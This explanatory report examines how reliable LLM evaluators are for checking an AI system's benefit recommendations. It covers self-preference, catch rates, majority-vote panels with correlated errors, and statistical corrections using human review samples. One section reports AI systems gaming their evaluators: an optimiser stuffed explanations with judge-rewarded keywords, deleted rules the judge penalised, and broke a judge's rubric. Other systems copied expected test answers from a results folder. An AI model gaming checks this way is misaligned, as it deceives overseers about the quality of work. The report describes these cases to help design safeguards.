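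Upgrading an office's software to a more capable model may not remove an evaluator's bias toward its own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) covers a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes increased it.

Using an evaluator from a different company is a sensible precaution, but it does not address the other biases. In the Polish exam, the judge and GPT-4.1 both came from OpenAI, yet the judge gave Anthropic's model a higher total. A bias toward its own maker's models therefore cannot explain the inflated scores. A general preference for AI-written text, which earlier research found in LLM judges, could have contributed because all three scripts were AI-written. At the benefits office, such a preference might lead the evaluator to flag caseworkers too often if it checked their decisions as well as the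 AI system's recommendations.

### Where evaluators match human graders

The best evidence for automated evaluators comes from tasks with clear criteria. In the RAND pilot by Dev and colleagues, evaluators matched or beat human graders, but those graders were not experts.

Al Masoud and colleagues summarise a 2026 review by Genovese and colleagues of about 65 papers on LLM judges in health care, covering uses such as checking clinical notes and answers to medical questions. The judges agreed well with clinicians on objective criteria such as factual accuracy, grammar and internal consistency. Their agreement with clinicians could come close to the level at which clinicians agree with each other, especially with a structured rubric and step-by-step reasoning. But if two doctors often disagree about a clinical note, an evaluator can match that level of agreement and still be unreliable.

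Karp and colleagues also tested models on questions with definite answers. The models read 101 past cases and extracted facts such as the date of the appeal, the fee paid and whether the appellant had notified the other side. GPT-4.1 answered 98.6 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and 98.1 per cent of those about dates, amounts and numbers. Ordinary code then calculated the deadlines. GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100 when it had to write the judgment.

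Even these high scores need checking against the base rate. Only 4 per cent of the appeals in the data were late, so a program that called every appeal on time would be right 96 per cent of the time. The task also involved extracting facts rather than evaluating another system's output, although an evaluator that compares a stated income with a payslip does much the same kind of reading.

The benefits office could therefore break its rubric into narrow questions. The evaluator could check whether the stated income matches the payslips and whether the recommendation cites a rule that is in force, while a caseworker decides whether two people at the same address are living as a couple. The office should measure the catch rate separately for each question, because an evaluator with an overall catch rate of 60 per cent might catch nearly every wrong income but almost no wrong decisions about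 couples.

### Tuning a system to the evaluator's score

An evaluator's catch rate applies only to the kind of output it was measured on. If a supplier later adjusts the AI system to get better scores, the errors the evaluator can detect become rarer, but those it misses remain or even multiply.

Part of the reason is statistical. An output's score reflects its true quality plus the evaluator's error, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of many versions tends to select for both. If quality and error vary independently and follow bell curves, the share of the apparent gain that is real is

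real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the versions vary as much in quality as in the evaluator's error, half of the gain in score is real. If the standard deviation of quality is half that of the error, only a fifth of the gain is real, and the rest comes from the evaluator's error.

A program that searches for higher scores can do more damage than this formula suggests, because it can find out what the evaluator rewards. Wahi used an AI optimiser to rewrite the instructions of a system that reviewed contracts, keeping changes that improved the score. An LLM judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimiser added a stock opening full of those keywords to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system got no better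 at identifying faulty clauses.

The faulty tax labels caused a similar problem. Because the judge treated correct warnings about missing tax clauses as mistakes, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the system's instructions, and the contract reviewer lost the ability to find a real fault. In a one-off evaluation, the same error would have produced only one wrong score.

Wahi also used an optimiser to improve a judge of software quality, but the optimiser deleted the judge's rubric. The judge then produced text that the surrounding software could not read, so the software gave everything a default score of 3. The human scores were closer on average to 3 than to the judge's original 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The optimiser selected the broken version as the best even though, like the benefits evaluator that approves everything, it examined nothing. A person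 discovered this during an audit.

Tuning can also make an evaluator look better than it is. One version gave the same score as the engineers on 80 per cent of the 15 projects that Wahi had used to tune it, but across all 54 projects its scores matched the reference scores only 51.9 per cent of the time. An office that adjusts its rubric until the evaluator does well on one set of claims therefore needs to measure the evaluator's accuracy on a second set that it did not use for tuning.

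Some systems scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract tests by copying the expected answers from a folder of earlier test results. Without access to that folder, the score was 68.1 per cent. The cheating was discovered by accident, because one badly written test required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No genuine review would do that, so a perfect score could only mean that the system had seen the answers. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases like this one.

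Wahi's main remedy is to stop the LLM judge from making the final decision. Fixed checks written in ordinary code can reject a change the judge has approved, and the judge cannot overrule them. The software also reverses a change if the pass rate falls. Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. They do not help when a judge rates a semicolon as more serious than a three-year commitment, a problem Wahi lists as unsolved.

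The evidence comes from one engineer's account of a system that the paper also recommends. The test sets contained 9 to 100 cases, and most pass rates come from a single run, so the percentages are rough. But the paper describes each failure in enough detail to show how it happened, and none required an unusual setup.

A supplier could cause the same problem at the benefits office without intending to deceive anyone, for example if its contract rewards a low number of flags. Suppose the moderate evaluator flags 610 recommendations a month, including 120 of the 200 wrong ones. After the supplier tunes its system, the system still makes 200 wrong recommendations, but the evaluator flags only 150 recommendations in total, including 40 of the wrong ones. Missed errors have doubled from 80 to 160, yet raw agreement with the correct verdicts has risen from 94.3 to 97.3 per cent. To notice the change,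 the office would have to revalidate the evaluator on a new sample of claims after every update. It should also keep those claims from the supplier, so that the system cannot be tuned to them.

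## Does a panel of evaluators remove the errors of a single one?

A panel that decides by majority vote removes errors made by only a minority of its members, but not errors that most of them share. If one evaluator misreads a payslip and two others read it correctly, the vote fixes the mistake. If all three count a one-off payment as monthly income, the mistake remains. A panel therefore helps less when its members are wrong about the same claims, which is often the case with language models.

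### The case for voting

The argument for panels goes back to a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If every juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the jurors' errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror. Its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows.

If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

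0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Voting raises accuracy from 80 to 89.6 per cent. Five such judges would reach 94.2 per cent, and nine would reach 98.0 per cent.

By the same theorem, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge if each judge is right less than half the time. An evaluator can judge 94 per cent of all claims correctly and still catch only 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations, because most recommendations are correct. Three such independent evaluators, voting by majority, would catch only 35 per cent of the errors.

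In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed a panel of smaller language models that did better than a single large judge across six datasets. But a panel that beats one particular judge, or the average judge, may still lose to the best one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, explains that when judges tend to make the same mistakes, a vote dilutes the best judge's verdict with weaker ones that add little information.

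### How many judges a panel is worth

Evaluators may make the same mistakes for several reasons. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and an office would probably give every evaluator the same claim file and rubric. The error correlation, r, measures how much their errors overlap. It is 0 if one evaluator's error on an item doesn't change the likelihood that another will err on it, and 1 if they always err together.

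If every pair in a panel of n evaluators has the same correlation, the effective number of evaluators is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

n_eff is the number of independent scores whose average would have the same variance as the average of the panel's n correlated scores. If each score has variance σ² and each pair of scores has correlation r, the panel's average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If the scores were independent, it would be σ²/n.

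Three judges with r = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. Nine are equivalent to 1.8, and no panel is equivalent to more than 2, because the formula approaches 1/r as the panel grows.

A large panel can also look more reliable than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) separates an evaluator's bias from the random variation in its scores. Averaging twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones. But the random variation falls to 0.29 of a single evaluator's, so the average is much steadier than one evaluator's score and almost as biased.

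### Voting rules at the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office runs three evaluators, each of which catches 60 per cent of the 200 wrong recommendations and flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 correct ones. The office could combine their verdicts in three ways:

- majority: the software flags a recommendation if at least two evaluators object
- unanimous approval: a recommendation passes only if all three approve, so one objection is enough to flag it
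- any approval: a recommendation passes if at least one evaluator approves, so the software flags it only if all three object.

If the evaluators' errors are independent, all three miss the same wrong recommendation with probability 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. Requiring unanimous approval therefore lets through about 13 of the 200 errors. At least one evaluator objects to a correct recommendation with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent, so the office also flags 1,398 correct recommendations.

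Now suppose that, on each claim, there is a 0.5 probability that the three evaluators act as a single evaluator and all give the same verdict. Otherwise they err independently. The correlation between any two evaluators' errors is then 0.5. All figures are illustrative.

| Rule | Errors missed (independent) | Correct ones flagged (independent) | Errors missed (r = 0.5) | Correct ones flagged (r = 0.5) |
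|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80 | 490 | 80 | 490 |
| Majority | 70 | 71 | 75 | 281 |
| Unanimous approval | 13 | 1,398 | 46 | 944 |
| Any approval | 157 | 1 | 118 | 246 |

A majority vote mainly reduces needless flags. It hardly improves the catch rate, because each evaluator catches only slightly more than half of the errors. Accepting an output when any one evaluator approves it would suit an office that cares far more about delay than about mistakes. Only requiring unanimous approval catches many more errors than a single evaluator does, and correlation between the evaluators reduces that gain from 67 errors to 34.

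The office could also catch more errors by making one evaluator stricter. The strict evaluator in the earlier example caught 90 per cent of errors and flagged 15 per cent of correct recommendations. If the office used that setting on about 46 per cent of claims, chosen at random, and the moderate setting on the rest, it would flag 944 correct recommendations, as many as the correlated panel, and miss about 52 errors, compared with the panel's 46. The panel therefore catches about six more errors a month, at three times the running cost. If its evaluators erred independently, it would catch about 12 more.

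Even these figures depend on more than the correlation between pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that groups of models with the same error rates and pairwise correlations can still differ in how often all of them fail at once. At the benefits office, with a 60 per cent catch rate and a correlation of 0.5, all three evaluators could miss anywhere from 32 to 56 errors in common. The office should therefore count these joint misses directly, on claims that caseworkers have decided separately. A voting rule can flag an error that every evaluator has approved only if it also flags every other unanimous approval.

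### Unanimous juries on database queries

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested unanimous approval on SQL queries, which retrieve data from a database. The researchers asked 15 open models to write queries for 82 requests about an online shop. The six best models then served as judges and reviewed all 492 queries that the six had written. A query counted as correct only if it gave the same results as a human-written query on ten test databases. The researchers tried every possible committee, from single judges to all six.

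Single judges varied widely. Some accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60 per cent of the wrong ones, a catch rate below 40 per cent. Ullah and Serwadda summarise performance with Youden's J, which here equals the catch rate minus the false flag rate. The best single judges scored just under 0.4, and the best pairs and trios scored slightly higher. Committees of four or five let few wrong queries through but rejected more of the correct ones, much as expected from the benefits office arithmetic.

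The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. Committees with the two strongest models often ranked near the top, and those with weaker models tended to rank near the bottom. One of the weaker models could not tell its own correct queries from its incorrect ones.

Ullah and Serwadda recommend a small unanimous panel of strong models over a single judge. Their study only partly supports this, because they did not test majority voting or compare the panels with a single judge at a stricter setting. They also did not report error correlations. The strongest models wrote correct queries for almost all the requests, so the results for those models are based on very few wrong queries.

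### Measurements of shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

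Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they had neither in common. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 130 models. They compared models of similar ability from different developers and corrected for the overlap that accuracy alone would produce. Mistakes still became more alike as capability rose. They warn that this could undermine juries of language models.

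Similarity also affects a single judge's verdicts. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. A benefits office should therefore check how similar its evaluators are to the system that writes the recommendations, as well as to each other.

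Kohli measured a panel's effective size. Nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct label. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli tried giving more accurate judges more weight, and also a statistical method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes. These closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that predicted for independent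 judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with most people is not necessarily wrong. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to panels, because an office can identify its best evaluator only by testing all of them on claims with known answers. However, an office needs such claims anyway to validate a panel.

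In a legal test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models also scored lower than the best single model, at 84.3 per cent against 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The models were answering questions rather than checking another system's work, so the figures may differ for evaluators.

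### Mixing model families

Choosing evaluators from different companies, a common remedy, made little difference in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

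Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may not help much. If two evaluators wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur even with independent errors. Only the second depends on correlation.

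One study tested 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims, using both the models' answers and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

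The formula gives a similar result for two evaluators at the benefits office that each miss 40 per cent of errors (illustrative figures). Reducing their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower the number of errors both miss from 49 to 44. Raising both catch rates from 60 to 70 per cent, with the correlation still at 0.36, would lower the number to 33. An office that replaces a good evaluator with a weaker one for the sake of variety could easily miss more errors.

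Chen's data suggest that even a large and varied pool of models has common blind spots. All 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all would fail on only 2.3 per cent. Chen still found that, among models of similar quality, a varied group did better than a group with highly correlated errors. The gains came from models that failed on different questions. An office has to test for this because it cannot tell from company names.

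### Disagreement as a warning sign

Under Dussert's rule, a person reviews a case when the judges' scores diverge. If the scores are close, the software treats the evaluation as reliable and no one needs to look. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence of reliability than this rule implies.

In Kohli's results, disagreement among the nine judges identified riskier cases. The majority was wrong on 37 per cent of the sentence pairs when at least one judge disagreed, and on 9.1 per cent when all nine agreed. But if the judges had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong only about 0.02 per cent of the time.

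At the benefits office with three correlated evaluators (r = 0.5, illustrative figures), the verdicts would divide as follows:

| Verdicts | Wrong recommendations | Correct recommendations | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three approve | 46 | 8,856 | 0.5% |
| Split | 72 | 698 | 9% |
| All three object | 82 | 246 | 25% |

If caseworkers read only the split cases, they would see 72 of the 200 errors. Another 46 would take effect with unanimous approval. Unanimous approval lowers the chance of an error from 2 to 0.5 per cent, but approval by a single evaluator already lowers it to 0.9 per cent.

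Unanimous objections are even easier to misread. Three out of four concern correct recommendations, because correct recommendations are so common and the evaluators often wrongly object to the same ones. If the evaluators were independent, 43 of 44 unanimous objections would concern real errors. An office that assumed independence might let its software automatically reverse every recommendation that all the evaluators objected to, which would turn 246 correct results into wrong ones every month.

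Judges can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the claim. Dussert found that changing the order of the questions on a judge's checklist could lower its agreement with the correct answers by 25 percentage points on one criterion. Scores are also comparable only if several judges assess the same thing. In Dussert's software, several judges assess the same criterion in a testing mode, but in normal operation each criterion has one judge. An office that wanted to use disagreement on live cases would have to run at least two judges per criterion.

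Running one model several times is a cheaper way to get several verdicts, but agreement among them is even weaker evidence that they are right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of the tests, and in nearly half of those tests that answer was wrong. A smaller model was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

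### Errors that come from the shared setup

Evaluators can make the same errors even if the models are quite different. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) examines a system that searches companies' annual reports for debt covenants, which are conditions a borrower has promised its lenders it will meet. Four models looked for numerical limits, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings, in 15,600 reports. All four received the same extracts and instructions.

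Two stronger models then read 420 of the reports in full, and Gun settled the cases where they differed. Among the reports in which all four original models had found no limit, an estimated 5 per cent contained one. All four had missed the limit in about one in eight of all the reports that contained one. Of the 60 sampled reports on which the four models disagreed, 48 contained a limit, so disagreement was again a good reason to look more closely.

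Gun traced all 16 unanimous misses in the sample to rules that the models shared. In five cases, the software had left the relevant passage out of the extracts. In eight, the instructions did not cover that kind of clause, and in two, the limit was a formula that the software did not count as a number. In the last case, all four models found the clause, but it ran across a page break, so their quotations did not match the text exactly and the software rejected them.

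The 5 per cent estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2.5 to 9.2 per cent. It also depends on a broad definition of a covenant limit, and falls to about 1 per cent if only the plainest kind counts. But even a perfect model could not have found a passage it never received. Likewise, if the benefits office's scanning software dropped the second page of a payslip, adding more evaluators would not recover the missing information.

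An office can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one. The benefits office could ask its evaluators separately whether a household is entitled to a payment and whether it is not. The check gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because evaluators that accept the false statement and reject the true one don't contradict themselves.

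### What panels do improve

Panels work well against errors that differ from one evaluator to the next, such as random variation between runs, occasional misreadings and quirks that only one model has. In the benefits example, a majority vote cut the number of correct files needlessly flagged for caseworkers from 490 to 281 a month, even with a correlation of 0.5. It also missed slightly fewer errors than a single evaluator.

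The gains can be large when models solve a problem instead of judging an existing solution. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), one model produced 12 attempts at each problem. Four models from different families then each solved the problem without seeing the attempts, and the software picked the answer that most of them reached. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, this method was right 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent for taking the most common answer among the first model's own attempts and 30.0 per cent for letting that model score its attempts.

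Liu's explanation is that wrong answers to a mathematics problem tend to differ from one another, while correct answers are the same. The advantage was too small to rule out chance on graduate-level science questions, where all four models gave the same wrong answer 3 per cent of the time. On a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question, they did so 14 per cent of the time.

The benefits office could use this design for the part of its work that resembles mathematics. Each model would calculate the household's entitlement from the file without seeing the recommendation, and the software would compare the amounts. Three models that misread different payslips would probably calculate three different amounts. The design protects less well when the answer is only "grant" or "refuse", because any two models that are wrong then give the same answer.

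Giving each judge different criteria to score may also help. When Dussert averaged the scores of four small judges, the result matched the correct answers 61.8 per cent of the time. That was no better than a typical judge on the panel and worse than the best one, which scored 69.1 per cent. Assigning each criterion to the judge that handled it best raised the figure to 72.6 per cent. But Dussert chose and tested the judges on the same 49 cases, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

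Giving evaluators different information is probably more useful than choosing evaluators from different companies. The readers in Gun's study found the missing limits because they had the complete reports and different instructions. At the benefits office, one evaluator could compare the recommendation with the original payslips, while ordinary code checked the stated income against the employer's tax records. If the scanning software lost a page, the tax records would still show the income.

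## How many human reviews are still needed when automated scores exist?

The number depends on what the reviews are for. To estimate how often a system errs, an office can have people review a random sample and use automated scores to make the estimate more precise. The scores reduce the number of human reviews the office needs, but often by less than half. A sample helps decide one person's claim only if it includes that claim.

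### Error rates and individual cases

The United States uses sampling to estimate error rates in its largest food benefit, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Each state reviews a random sample of its cases, and the US Department of Agriculture reviews some of them again. The *Sampling* provisions of the Code of Federal Regulations normally require a state with 60,000 or more households to review at least 2,400 cases a year. The minimum is the same for a state with a million households, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of cases reviewed and hardly at all on their share of the total.

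Under *Determination of State agency program performance* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a state can owe money if its error rate is too far above the national figure two years in a row. The rate does not determine what any particular household should receive.

Suppose caseworkers at the benefits office review 500 of the month's 10,000 recommendations and find 11 wrong ones (all figures for the office are illustrative). The office can correct those 11 and estimate that about 2 per cent of the rest are also wrong. Another 189 wrong recommendations remain among the 9,500 that nobody reviewed, and even a more precise estimate would not show which ones they are.

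### Correcting the evaluator's average

An office that relied only on its automated evaluator would get the error rate badly wrong. The moderate evaluator from the earlier examples catches 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and flags 5 per cent of correct ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a 2026 paper, gives a formula for the resulting average, which in the terms used here is

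share flagged = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false flag rate

At the office this is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.1 per cent, about three times the true error rate. Scoring more claims would not help, because the average would only get closer to 6.1 per cent.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to correct such an average with a small number of human labels. At the benefits office it would work as follows:

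1. The evaluator gives every recommendation a 1 if it looks wrong and a 0 if it looks correct. The average over all 10,000 is 6.1 per cent.
2. The office draws 500 claims at random, and caseworkers decide them without seeing the evaluator's verdict. They find 11 wrong recommendations, or 2.2 per cent.
3. The evaluator flagged 32 of the same 500, or 6.4 per cent. The average human-minus-automated difference is therefore −4.2 percentage points.
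4. The office adds this difference to the average from the first step and gets 1.9 per cent.

The evaluator's average score on a random sample will, on average, equal its average score on all claims, so the two cancel out and leave the average human verdict. The correction therefore removes the evaluator's average bias, however large it is and even if its cause is unknown. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the difference estimator. SNAP uses a closely related calculation, with the states' findings in place of the automated scores and the federal findings in place of the human labels.

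### When the correction fails

The sample has to be random. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims come from self-employed people and contain half of the 200 errors. If caseworkers replaced every self-employed claim in the sample with an easier one, the corrected estimate would be about 1.6 per cent instead of 2. SNAP's sampling rules forbid such substitutions. An office may still review some kinds of claim more often, as long as it sets the probabilities in advance and weights the results accordingly.

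The sample must also come from the same population as the claims it is used to correct. In the earlier example, a supplier tuned its system to the evaluator, and flags fell from 610 to 150 while the system still made 200 errors. An office that kept using last month's correction would subtract 4.2 points from 1.5 per cent and get an impossible negative error rate, but a smaller change could produce a wrong rate that nobody notices.

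The corrected estimate is only as accurate as the human labels. If the true error rate is 2 per cent and caseworkers miss 30 per cent of the wrong recommendations in the sample, the estimate will tend towards 1.4 per cent, even with millions of automated scores.

States used human reviewers to measure their SNAP error rates. They could earn bonuses for low rates and pay penalties for high ones, so they had a reason to find few errors. In 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that all eight states it visited had used consultants or review committees to explain away errors instead of reporting them. It concluded that the process understated the national error rate. The agency running the programme objected that the auditors had misunderstood some of its policies and had examined under 2 per cent of the cases. The auditors replied that they had selected the cases at random.

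A separate review found data quality problems in 42 of the 53 state agencies, according to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. As a result, USDA could not calculate a national error rate for fiscal year 2015, because federal re-reviews could not make up for unreliable state data.

### What each human label is worth

The correction removes bias, but it can make an estimate less precise. With 500 human labels alone, the office's margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. With the full correction, it rises to 2.1 points, because the moderate evaluator raises so many false flags that the differences between its verdicts and the caseworkers' vary more than the caseworkers' verdicts do.

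The remedy is to give the evaluator less weight:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (automated average on all claims − automated average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the full correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the evaluator. *PPI++* (2023) proposes choosing λ from the data. If there are so many automated scores that their overall average is practically certain, the variance of the estimate is

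(variance of human labels − 2λ × covariance + λ² × variance of automated scores) / n

Here n is the number of human labels, and the covariance measures how far human and automated scores vary together. The variance is smallest when λ equals the covariance divided by the variance of the automated scores. It is then

variance of human labels × (1 − r²) / n

where r is the correlation between human and automated scores. A sample of n/(1 − r²) human labels without an evaluator would have the same variance. At r = 0.7, each label is worth 1/(1 − 0.49), or 1.96 labels, so 500 labels are worth 980.

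The moderate evaluator does much worse. Its verdicts match the correct ones 94.3 per cent of the time, but the correlation is only 0.32 because most of its flags are false. At the best λ, about 0.19, 500 human labels combined with its scores are as informative as about 558 labels alone. An evaluator that flagged 2 per cent of recommendations at random would reach 96 per cent agreement but add no information to the labels.

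These figures assume that the office knows the best λ. In practice it has to estimate λ from the same few human labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error this adds can outweigh the benefit of using the evaluator. If scores follow a bell curve, the evaluator helps only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 50.

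Rare errors make the requirement much stricter. Mani and colleagues also give an exact formula for a version of the method that estimates λ on each half of the labels and applies it to the other half. For the moderate evaluator, the formula gives a break-even point of about 200 labels. With fewer, the office would do better to ignore the evaluator, because even 200 claims contain only about four wrong recommendations to judge the evaluator's usefulness by.

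Using all the labels both to choose λ and to make the estimate avoids splitting the sample, but it can make the estimate look more certain than it is. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, the confidence intervals contained the true value only 87 per cent of the time, although the correlation was 0.81.

### Planning the sample in advance

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats deciding in advance how many human reviews to pay for as a sample-size calculation, like those for clinical trials. Kim objects to the common practice of collecting human ratings to show that an automated evaluator agrees with people, then discarding them and relying on the evaluator alone. In the proposed design, the evaluator rates every item, people rate a random subset, and the final estimate uses both sets of ratings.

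The estimate combines a prediction of the human rating with a correction weighted by each item's chance of selection. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it remains valid if either the prediction model or the selection probabilities are right. The office sets the selection probabilities itself, so it knows they are right, and a poor evaluator makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

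The office first works out n*, the number of human reviews it would need without an evaluator. With N automated scores, Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give the number of human reviews it still needs:

n = N(1 − r²) / (N/n* − r²)

In Kim's example, n* = 200 and r² = 0.70 (a correlation of about 0.84). With 2,000 automated scores, 65 human reviews are enough. An investigator who can get 100 human reviews needs only 400 automated scores.

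The number of human reviews needed never falls below n*(1 − r²), which is 60 in this example, however many scores the evaluator produces. Extra scores from a weak evaluator save few human reviews. For n* = 100 and r² = 0.1, doubling the automated scores from 200 to 400 reduces the human reviews needed from 95 to 92. If r² is 0.8, the same doubling reduces them from 33 to 25.

Suppose the benefits office wants to know its error rate on a year's 120,000 claims to within half a percentage point. Without an automated evaluator, it needs about 3,010 human reviews.

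| Correlation r | Worth of each human label | Human reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3,010 |
| 0.32 (moderate evaluator) | 1.1 | 2,710 |
| 0.70 | 2.0 | 1,560 |
| 0.84 | 3.3 | 920 |

At 25 minutes per review, the moderate evaluator would save the office about 125 hours of work a year. This does little to reduce the work needed for the estimate, though the evaluator might still be worth having for the errors it finds.

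Kim also shows how to divide reviews between kinds of item. In one example, 1,000 items fall into two equal groups, with r² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The valid design with the fewest human reviews needs 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total. Another valid design, with most of the reviews in the first group, needs 195. However, the best division saves at most 12.9 per cent in Kim's examples compared with reviewing the same share of every group, and barely 2 per cent when the groups are fairly similar.

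The main practical difficulty is that r² has to come from a pilot study. If the pilot overstates r², the office will order too few human reviews and get a less precise estimate than planned. Kim suggests using a deliberately low r². The method also treats human ratings as correct and assumes one rater per item, so it does not account for disagreement among caseworkers. Kim's figures come from the formula and have not been tested on real reviews.

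### Why the saving rarely exceeds half

A better evaluator would raise the correlation, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that r² cannot exceed 0.5 when the evaluator is no more accurate than the system it checks. The automated scores can then at most double the value of the human labels. This limit matters most for new AI models, which are often better than the models available to judge them.

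The benefits office has the same problem because its system is right 98 per cent of the time. A far better evaluator might catch all 200 wrong recommendations and flag only 200 correct ones. Its verdicts would also be right 98 per cent of the time, but half of its flags would be false. The correlation would be 0.70, making each human label worth 1.96 labels used without the evaluator. To raise that figure above two, the evaluator would have to make fewer mistakes than the system does.

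The proof assumes that scores are yes or no, that the human-labelled cases are a simple random sample, and that the estimation method is unbiased. It also assumes that the evaluator's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system's outputs. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to evaluators that report a probability, though only for the weighted correction described above. If the evaluator makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum rises from two to four.

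In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot replies, the possible gain from yes-or-no scores was usually below a factor of two, and often well below. It exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit still applies to newer judges if the systems they check have improved as much.

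Dorner and colleagues think the limit can be avoided where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. This might be true of some errors in a benefits office. For instance, comparing a stated income with tax records is easier than working out a household's entitlement. Sampling different kinds of claim separately could also help a little, but in the researchers' tests with leading models, this approach rarely raised the gain above a factor of two.

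### Letting the evaluator answer only when it is confident

The human reviews described so far are used to estimate an average. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses them to decide which individual verdicts to accept. In its method, called selective evaluation, the evaluator model gives a verdict only if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, it gets no automated verdict.

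Language models tend to overstate their confidence, so Jung and colleagues measure it indirectly. They show the model examples of several people's past judgements, have it imitate each person in turn, and treat agreement among the imitations as confidence.

They then set the threshold using cases that people have already judged. The software starts with a very strict threshold, counts how often the evaluator disagrees with people on cases above it, and calculates the highest plausible disagreement rate. It lowers the threshold step by step as long as this upper bound stays within the user's chosen limit.

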